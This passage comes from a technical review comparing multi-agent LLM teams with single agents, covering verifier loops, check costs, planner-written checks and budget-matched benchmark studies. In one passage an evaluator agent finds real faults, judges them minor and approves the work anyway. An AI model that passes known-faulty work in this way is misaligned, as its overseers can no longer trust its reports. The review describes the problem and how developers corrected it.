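2. The verifier runs a check. A script turns the emails off on the settings page, marks a test order as shipped and counts the emails sent.
3. The verifier gives a verdict. One email went out, so the work fails.
4. The verifier adds feedback: the page saved `email_opt_out`, but the server looked for `shipping_emails`.
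5. A coder repairs the code, and the verifier runs the check again.
6. After a set number of failed rounds, code ends the loop and returns the problem to the planner or the user.

Repair depends heavily on the verifier's feedback. The verifier that Crawford and colleagues built for BMW returns only true or false, so the planner has to infer what went wrong. The limit on rounds matters because the check may be wrong. Without a limit, the coder could keep changing correct code indefinitely to meet a requirement the shop never set.

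### Three kinds of check

An executable test, like the script above, runs the work and compares the output with the expected result. A model can also judge the work against written criteria, such as "the page and the server use the same name for the setting". Or a model can judge with only an instruction to decide whether the work is correct.

Executable tests take little compute to rerun and usually give the same verdict each time, but someone has to write them, and agents tend to write tests that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programs to check solutions to 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on solutions the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. The programs from GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted only 67%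 of correct solutions.

Most of the wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In a customer-service task about a credit card, for example, GPT-6 Astra's program had a list of permitted tools that omitted a harmless look-up query. All nine correct solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. The model had written a sample solution to test its program, but the sample didn't use the query either, and it never passed. Yin and colleagues suggest confirming that a check accepts one correct solution, and then that it accepts other valid ones.

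Models that judge answers directly tend to accept too many wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports a model with 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of mathematics problems. One exception is a specialised mathematics model, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

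### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth running when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

Here p is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is the loss prevented by catching it, minus the cost of the repair. The cost of running the check is c, the chance that it rejects correct work is f, and the cost of each false alarm is A.

Suppose the coders' work on the email feature has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and the verifier catches 60% of faults. Each fault caught saves the shop $50. The check costs $0.50 in tokens. It also rejects correct work 10% of the time, and each false rejection wastes $4 on needless repairs. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.6 × $50 = $6, and the expected cost is $0.50 + 0.8 × 0.1 × $4 = $0.82, so the check is worth running.

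If a better model makes a fault only 2% of the time, the benefit falls to $0.60 and the cost rises to $0.89, because there is more correct work to reject wrongly. With these figures, the check costs more than it saves when the chance of a fault is below about 3%.

OpenAI applies a similar formula to individual comments from its code reviewer, weighing the savings from a correct comment against the time a person spends checking it and the damage from a false alarm (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. A coder agent in an automatic loop is less likely to ignore false alarms, but may break working code in response.

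### Checks written by the planner

The planner has information about what later workers need from each part of the task, so it is in a good position to write the criteria. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called VeriMAP. For each subtask, VeriMAP's planner writes instructions, names the expected outputs and adds checks, some of them Python tests and others written criteria for a model to apply. A subtask must pass every check. If it fails three times, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

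The planner used GPT-4.1, while the workers and the verifier used the much cheaper GPT-4o mini. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent, a team without checks, and a team whose verifier judged work only against the subtask's instructions. The five test sets cover questions that draw on several news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard) and mathematics (GSM8K and Olympiads). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

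| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Team without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Team with ordinary checks | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| VeriMAP, first plan only | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

The single agent beat the team without checks on all five sets and beat the team with ordinary checks on four. VeriMAP beat the single agent on every set, with its largest gains on MultiHopRAG (9.8 points) and BigCodeBench-Hard (4.05 points).

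Neither gain is strong evidence that planner-written checks beat a single agent. On MultiHopRAG, ordinary checks already gave 9.2 of the 9.8 points. BigCodeBench-Hard had only 74 test tasks, so the 4.05-point gain is three tasks. VeriMAP could also replan after a failure, and without replanning it scored below the single agent on three of the five sets. The results also depend on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, while a single Sonnet 4 agent scored 84.4%.

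The case for planner-written checks over ordinary ones is stronger, at least for programming and mathematics. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the team with ordinary checks solved 28.4% of the tasks, and its verifier accepted a wrong final program on all of the other 71.6%. VeriMAP's planner-written checks accepted wrong programs on only 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct programs on 21.6%.

One Olympiad mathematics problem asks for a value of x that does not satisfy an equation for any value of a. Workers in both teams answered 2 and −2, but −2 satisfies the equation for every a. The ordinary verifier had only the previous step's output as context and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's plan had passed information from the first step to the last and included a Python check, which caught the mistake, and the worker corrected it on the next attempt. Such catches were rare on this set, though.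 VeriMAP's checks accepted wrong answers to 55.4% of the problems, nearly all the ones it got wrong.

VeriMAP generally cost more than the single agent, by about a tenth of a cent per task. The difference was small partly because GPT-4o mini's input tokens cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-4.1's. Workers made up most of the cost, followed by the verifier and then the planner. VeriMAP's planner cost more than the ordinary team's because it also wrote the checks, but on programming tasks its verifier cost less because running a Python test needs no model call. Stricter checks also led to more repairs. VeriMAP averaged 1.85 rounds of planning on BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 1.07 for the ordinary team.

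### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Building a whole application costs far more than answering a test question. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a system with a planner, a coder called the generator, and a verifier called the evaluator.

The planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and revised the proposal with the evaluator until they agreed. After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application in a web browser and checked the database. It graded the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to fix the problems.

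Anthropic tested the team on a request for a program that lets users make retro video games. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 finished in 20 minutes for $9. The team, running the same model, took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games did not respond to the controls. In the team's version, the developer could move a character and play.

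The evaluator's findings were specific enough to act on. One of the 27 criteria for the level editor was that users could drag the mouse to fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator found that the tool placed tiles only at the start and end of the drag, because the code did not properly call the filling function when the user released the mouse.

The evaluator was more lenient in early runs, when it found real faults, judged them minor and approved the work anyway. The developer made it stricter by reading its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revising its prompt over several rounds. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a generator critical of its own work.

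The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. It covers one application, and the team also had a planner, a more ambitious specification and a far larger budget. It didn't include a single agent with an equal budget, or one specifically told to test its own work, although that instruction can produce much of the improvement gained from using a team.

Anthropic removed parts of the harness as its models improved. An earlier version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly replaced the coder with a fresh agent that worked from written notes, because the model rushed to finish as its context filled up. Opus 4.5 largely didn't rush in this way, so Anthropic stopped replacing the coder. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also removed the sprints and ran the evaluator at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. It kept the planner because the coder built less ambitious applications without it.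 It also kept the evaluator, but found it unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, as the formula predicts when p falls.

The simplified team then built a music-production program:

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 127 min | $71.08 |
| Three rounds of checking | 25 min | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 73 min | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

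Checking made up only 8% of the cost, but the repairs that followed made up another 34%. The repairs fixed real gaps in the first build, such as users being unable to move audio clips along the timeline. The evaluator could not judge the music because Claude cannot hear, and Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the music was poor. They also caution against reading the drop from $200 to about $125 as a measured saving, since the two applications were different.

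### Mistakes that coder and verifier share

A verifier adds little if it misses the same errors as the coder. This can happen when both agents rely on the same specification, the verifier has read the coder's reasoning, or both run on the same model. Changing the verifier's model is unlikely to help with a gap in the specification, such as the shop's unconfirmed addresses.

A verifier with a fresh context doesn't see the coder's reasoning, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their own work, even though they caught the same errors when they came from outside.

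Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also reported that a model reviews its work better in a new session. A later reanalysis in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) weakened this result. It used 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors. After Song excluded one run of uncertain origin, fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing twice in the same session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh-session review.

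Planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes naturally. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested natural errors from six small open models answering questions about medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, accepting 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had produced it, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

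Giving a model a fresh context, with its first answer hidden, can still leave most of its errors in place. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first attempt, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Larger models working on code may do better.

Using a different model as the verifier usually helps more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models and compared the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepted with the accuracy of all answers. Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checks by a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. Checks were also more useful in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A verifier can test a completed Sudoku without solving it, but it usually has to know a fact to check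 it.

Song's results suggest the same. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two GPT-5.4 reviews. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched each finding to a description in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

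Better coders can also make errors harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and fooled verifiers more often than weaker models' did. At OpenAI, the coder and the reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that code changes there followed 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on human work. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

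Repeating a check gives less protection than it seems to, because a wrong answer that passes one check is more likely to pass the next. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and each check accepts all the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, five in a row would accept only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the wrong answers, and 99.8% of accepted answers would be right. Han calculates that with a correlation of 0.3 between checks, only 95.3% would be right, which makes the error rate among accepted answers 20 times higher. If the verifier can never catch a tenth of the errors, no number of checks can raise the share of accepted answers that are right above 91%.

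Adding judges from other companies doesn't fully solve this either. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptance by asking the same model a narrower question. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then looked for that detail in a fresh context, without seeing either answer, and the verdict depended on what it found. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. For the shop, a similarly narrow check would count the emails sent to customers after they turn emails off, instead of asking a model whether the code looks correct.

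## Teams against single agents on the same budget

In most comparisons so far, including those by Vals AI and Anthropic, the team spent more than the single agent, so the extra spending could explain its gains. To test whether dividing the work helps, researchers need a matched budget, meaning the same spending limit for both.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Whether debate between agents appears to help depends on the baseline. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question separately, read one another's answers and then answered again. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged the results over 14 pairs of model and benchmark. The debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. But a majority vote over the agents' five first answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion that followed lowered accuracy while using more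 computation.

Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team's gain counts as evidence for coordination only if the baseline could spend at least as much as the team. A baseline that scores at least as well as the team without spending more rules out a gain. Any other result is inconclusive, such as when a team wins while spending more or loses while spending less. In an audit of nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the baseline could also sample several answers.

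The size of a matched baseline depends on which resource the researcher matches. With K agents and T rounds, a debate makes KT calls. From the second round on, though, each agent also reads the other agents' latest answers, so in tokens the debate costs as much as this many separate answers:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model generates; the rest are the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = ½, the debate makes 10 calls but uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. The gap widens with team size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested up to 30 agents and found that a debate's input grew faster than the number of agents. When agents only corrected themselves, their input grew in proportion to the number of agents.

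### How the choice of budget changes the winner

Researchers can match a team and a single agent on thinking tokens, total tokens, money, waiting time, the number of separate attempts, or calls to tools and verifiers. They can rarely match all of these at once, and which system does better can depend on which ones they match.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol build 30 Python libraries from written descriptions in NL2Repo, either alone or as the orchestrator of workers running the same model. They then scored the code as it stood at different points in each run. The table shows the average percentage of hidden tests passed.

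| Budget | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16.9 | 47.2 |
| 20 minutes | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| $2 | 61.7 | 17.8 |
| $3 | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| Until the agents stop | 67.7 | 70.6 |

All five rows describe the same runs. The team is far ahead after five minutes because its workers write modules in parallel, and NL2Repo's tests check each module separately. It is far behind at $3 because all those workers spend money at once. The $3 comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, since the orchestrator was not told about the limit and might have created fewer workers if it had been.

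Equal step limits can also hide unequal token use. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team workflows with a single agent, all running GPT-4.1, on ten benchmarks with 3,302 questions in total. Every agent run had the same step limit, but a workflow could start several runs, so the teams used from a third to 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent. Five of the six teams scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower than the single agent. The sixth, EvoAgent, scored 79.7% against 76.7% and led in all three repetitions, but it used 27% more tokens, so its gain doesn't show that coordination helps when token budgets are equal.

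The ranking changed on GAIA, the set of practical questions that need tools. EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and hands the parts to executors, scored best. It answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. This result favors the team, but it comes from one run on 165 questions, and the difference is 15 correct answers.

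### The 260-configuration study

The broadest test with matched budgets is the later version of the study by Kim and colleagues, which covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked as a single agent and in the study's four kinds of team (independent, orchestrated, peer and hybrid), with the same prompts and tools throughout. One model was unavailable for two benchmarks, which leaves 260 configurations.

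The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, rounded to whole numbers, and the relative change from the single agent to the team.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Orchestrated team | Change | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysts' questions about companies | 35 | 63 | +80.8% | Orchestrated, +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Facts spread over web pages | 32 | 32 | +0.2% | Peers, +9.2% |
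| Workbench | Office jobs such as email and calendars | 63 | 62 | −1.2% | Peers, +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes to existing software | 52 | 51 | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34 | 28 | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by −0.3%. Whether a team helped or hurt depended almost entirely on the task.

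The run records show why. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and made the wall, in three steps. The orchestrated team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe look-up was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker had anything useful to do, and messages between the agents used up the budget.

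In a finance task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, did a shallow search of company filings, and spent its remaining steps looking into topics one at a time. In the team, one worker covered news and regulation, another covered filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. Each could work without the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

### Were the budgets really matched?

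Kim and colleagues aimed to give every arrangement the same maximum number of steps, and they report that each used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But the step limits in their appendix look less even. A single agent could take 10 steps, while the orchestrated team's three workers could each take three steps per round for up to five rounds, a total of 45 steps without counting the orchestrator's own. In practice, single agents averaged 7.2 steps and orchestrated teams averaged 27.7.

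The team could take more steps than the single agent, which makes its losses more convincing and its gains less convincing. In PlanCraft, the team did worse despite the extra steps. In finance, a single agent with 20 more steps might have closed part of the 28-point gap. It might also have stopped early, since single agents used only 7.2 of their 10 steps on average.

The step counts are also the source of a widely quoted figure, that an orchestrated team has a coordination overhead of 285%:

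(27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 2.85

The formula behind the 285% figure counts steps, although people often quote it as 285% more tokens and one passage of the paper uses the word "token". Step and token counts can differ a lot because later steps reread more text. On the paper's separate measure for tokens, single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as orchestrated teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), the teams must have used roughly three times as many tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a matched average of 4,800, unless the two figures count different kinds of token.

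Kim and colleagues also fitted a growth law for the number of steps T in a system of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 24 steps for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. If the formula holds, coordination takes up most of the steps in teams of more than three or four agents, so a fixed budget leaves very little for each agent's own work.

The law fits the data closely (R² = 0.974), but the data are averages for the five arrangements, each with at most four agents. How the agents are arranged matters about as much as how many there are. Three debating peers took 26.1 steps in total, compared with 11.4 for three independent agents. The figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations, and an orchestrator whose workers never message one another could take far fewer steps.

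### Error amplification

Another well-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams only 4.4 times. This can't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks.

The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on tokens in the run records. A simpler measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for orchestrated teams.

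The ordering is plausible, since an orchestrator can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final answer, while independent agents have no such check. Agents in the orchestrated teams lost track of established facts and contradicted themselves less often. But the amplification figure did not significantly predict how well a configuration scored once the researchers accounted for other factors (p = 0.66).

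### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops improving the score once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold comes from a regression formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In the formula, extra agents raise the predicted score slightly, but the benefit shrinks as the single agent's score rises and reaches zero at about 45%.

The crossing point could be well above or below 45%, because the slight benefit is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The shrinking effect is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004) but not after adjusting for similarities among configurations on the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The researchers call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains significant after the adjustment. But that result alone shows only that tasks that are easy for single agents are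 also easy for teams.

The individual results are more persuasive than the regression. The paper lists 18 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The orchestrated team did worse than the single agent in all nine pairings where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the other nine, the team did better in five, the same in two and worse in two.

Chance probably exaggerates this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and a single agent that got lucky is both more likely to score above 45% and harder for a team to beat. The averages also come from small samples. On SWE-bench Verified, single agents succeeded in 94 of 180 attempts and orchestrated teams in 91, which is the 3.1% loss. On Terminal-Bench, single agents succeeded 62 times and teams 50.

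A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. Single agents scored almost the same in finance and on Terminal-Bench, yet the orchestrated team scored 28 points higher in finance and nearly 7 lower on Terminal-Bench. A team that can spend more can still improve on a high score, as Vals AI's GPT-6 Sol team did against a single agent that scored 77.6%.

The full regression explains 37% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the left-out configurations. But for each of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would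 do best.

### Equal thinking budgets

Other researchers have matched only the tokens that models spend on reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, M the messages that a team produces from C, and Y the correct answer. Processing information cannot add to it, so M can reveal no more about Y than C does:

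I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A single agent that made perfect use of C could write the team's messages itself and then answer as the team would, so it could never do worse than the team.

Real models do not make perfect use of their context. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) split a task's information between two agents and compared the pair with a single agent that had all of it. The pair did better in a few cases. The argument also takes C as given, but an agent that researches companies or explores a codebase has to find its evidence first, and a team that looks in more places can find more of it.

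Tran and Kiela tested four models, without tools, on questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five team designs, which divided the same thinking budget among their workers. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the designs: workers that pass results down a chain, workers that solve separate parts in parallel, and workers that debate.

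| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Chain | Parallel parts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.0 |

The teams led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent led from 500 tokens up, though the debate design almost caught up at large budgets. The design closest to an orchestrator with parallel workers stayed behind throughout that range. The single agent often used fewer tokens than its budget allowed, which makes its results more impressive. The budgets exclude prompts, which teams repeat more often. Thinking-token counts for the Gemini models are approximate.

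Single agents and teams tended to fail differently. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a chain of agents. The chain had usually considered more people, places and other candidates when it won, and had often drifted away from the question when it lost.

The researchers then damaged the question's text to see when a team would win. The single agent stayed ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. The single agent also kept its lead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to the clutter in a real agent's context. Under the theory, teams can win when a context becomes hard to use, but in this experiment the chain won only when the text was severely damaged.

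*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with three roles to a single agent on a simulated shopping site. The team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, although the team cost 1.49 times as much. The difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Parallel workers on whole programs

Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that give a team more work to divide than short questions do. They used the 30 libraries from NL2Repo and 30 randomly selected tasks from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program. The agents cannot see the original's code, but they can run it and compare its output with their own. In the team condition, one added sentence allowed the orchestrator to delegate when useful. It delegated in every run, with a median of 7 to 10 workers.

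| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, single → team | Cost, single → team | Minutes, single → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% → 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 | 27 → 19 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% → 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 | 39 → 40 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% → 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 | 18 → 24 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% → 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 | 61 → 52 |

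(The costs for the two newer models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare token use and not actual bills.)

The teams scored 1 to 5 points higher than the single agents and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. More than half of the largest gain came from one program, hush, on which the GPT-6.1 Sol team passed 88% of tests and the single agent passed 13%. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, which is more than any team's overall gain.

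The final scores compare runs with unequal spending, because each single agent declared the program complete and stopped with most of the team's budget unspent. To see whether a single agent could do better, the researchers tried three ways of giving it something that a team provides.

#### More checking

On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, single agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even when those checks missed a lot. One agent rebuilding a database tool stopped without ever connecting its program to a database. The researchers therefore added an instruction to run the original program across its whole interface before writing any code, record what it did, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

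| Model | Single agent | Gain from a team | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction gave the single agent three quarters of the team's average gain and raised the cost by 50%, compared with 275% for the team. On atlas, a tool for managing database schemas, the single agent passed 47% of the tests without the instruction and 75% with it, while the team passed 77%.

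Atlas was not typical of the instruction's effect. The median gain from the instruction was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team, so a few large improvements account for much of the instruction's average gain. The team's advantage is also only loosely related to the amount of checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team ran barely more side-by-side tests against the original than the single agent did (a median of 17 and 15) but gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it ran 56 to the single agent's 19 and gained 2.8 points. The tests' coverage probably matters more than their number.

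The instruction also depends on having an original program to check against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, the researchers told the single agent to check every example in the written description instead, and it did worse on all four. Teams beat the single agent on three of them, by 6 to 10 points.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the team's shrinking gain to newer models working longer on their own. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol ran for an average of 67 minutes before stopping, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and passed 88% of the tests on atlas. But the trend depends on the choice of tasks. Ten of the 16 hard tasks were also in the random sample, and on those ten the median gain from a team rose with each newer model, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4. These results don't yet show that better models make teams unnecessary for hard programs.

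Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern on ProgramBench in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. They ran teams on all 200 tasks, and the gains were largest on the easy ones. The teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent. The single agents made only about 20 tool calls per task, while the teams made 44 to 140, so the single agents may have stopped too early even on easy programs.

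#### A fresh context

On three hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues kept agents from stopping early by sending a message to continue whenever one declared itself finished. After 8 to 12 hours, when a single agent was improving only slowly, they gave one copy of its code back to the same agent, with its long history, and another to a new agent with an empty history. They replaced the new agent every three hours.

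The fresh agents improved faster over the first hour in all six comparisons (three tasks with two models each), but finished clearly ahead in only one, with GPT-6.1 Sol working on delta, a program for viewing differences between files. In that comparison, the agent with the long history spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and passed no more tests six hours later. The fresh agents read the manual, tried a wide range of options, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

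The researchers also gave the same code to a new team. The team improved it sooner than the fresh single agents did, but its results were no better once it had spent the same amount of money. At equal spending, much of a team's benefit on a stalled project seems to come from its workers' empty contexts, which a single agent can get by starting again.

#### Code in separate files

Delta was also the only one of the three tasks where a team that worked from the start finished clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost, with both models. Fresh sessions closed most of that gap for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest that code structure explains the remaining gap. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files.

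This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments, because nobody varied the structure of the code directly and each set-up was run only once. The team was also told to split the program into modules and test each one. When a single agent was given the same instruction, it made up at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours.

Dividing the code also created new ways to fail. On solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the team's orchestrator added a check that rejected any text string followed by a line break, a pattern found in every import line. The orchestrator then ran 27 tests but missed the error because they all used one-line programs. The team finished 20 points behind the single agent. About a third of the tests it lost were traceable to code that the orchestrator broke, and the rest to features that never worked.

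In an additional run, a team of agents rebuilt the Lua programming language, with a different worker for each of Lua's nine standard libraries. Two of the libraries needed access to the interpreter's record of running functions, but no agent had the job of providing that access. This gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

A smaller test with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar overall results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, the team passed 95.5% of tests, compared with 90.7% for the single agent, but cost 3.1 times as much. The team's main advantage was speed. It led after two hours in all six further pairs of runs on delta and solar, and the single agent needed about four hours to reach a similar score.

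### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | Better choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each step needs the result of the one before | Single agent | The team's score halved in PlanCraft |
| One context can hold all the evidence | Single agent | It led at equal thinking budgets from 500 tokens up |
| Money is the tightest limit | Single agent | It led at $3 on NL2Repo and ProgramBench |
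| The single agent stops too early and has something to test against | Single agent with instructions to check more | Three quarters of the team's average gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, but little with newer models |
| Evidence is spread over separate sources | Team | Finance-Agent, and Jarvis on GAIA |
| Time is the tightest limit and the parts work separately | Team | 47% against 17% on NL2Repo after five minutes |
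| A long project has stopped improving | Fresh single agent, or a team if time is short | Similar results at equal cost, but the team was faster |

The two team wins on separate sources are tentative, because the finance team could take more steps than the single agent and Jarvis's win comes from a single run. The evidence for a single agent is stronger where the team lost despite spending more.

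For the online shop's email feature, these conditions mostly favour a single agent. The settings page and the server code have to use the same name for the customer's choice, and the relevant files fit in one context. If the first version has faults, the cheapest next step is to tell the agent to test the whole path from the switch to the email, or to start a new session on the existing code. A team is better suited to comparing the finances of 30 companies, particularly if the user needs the answer within the hour.

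## Ways to reduce coordination costs

When a team of agents costs three times as much as a single agent, the extra money goes on briefs, reports, copies of shared text and agents that contribute little. Researchers have found ways to cut each of these, but most measured the savings against wasteful teams, so a well-built system would save less than the reported figures suggest.

### Cutting links and agents

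When peer agents read all of one another's messages, many don't affect the answer. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four GPT-3.5 agents answering exam questions. Randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links between the agents improved their performance by up to 2.83%.

Their algorithm, AgentPrune, learns which links to delete:

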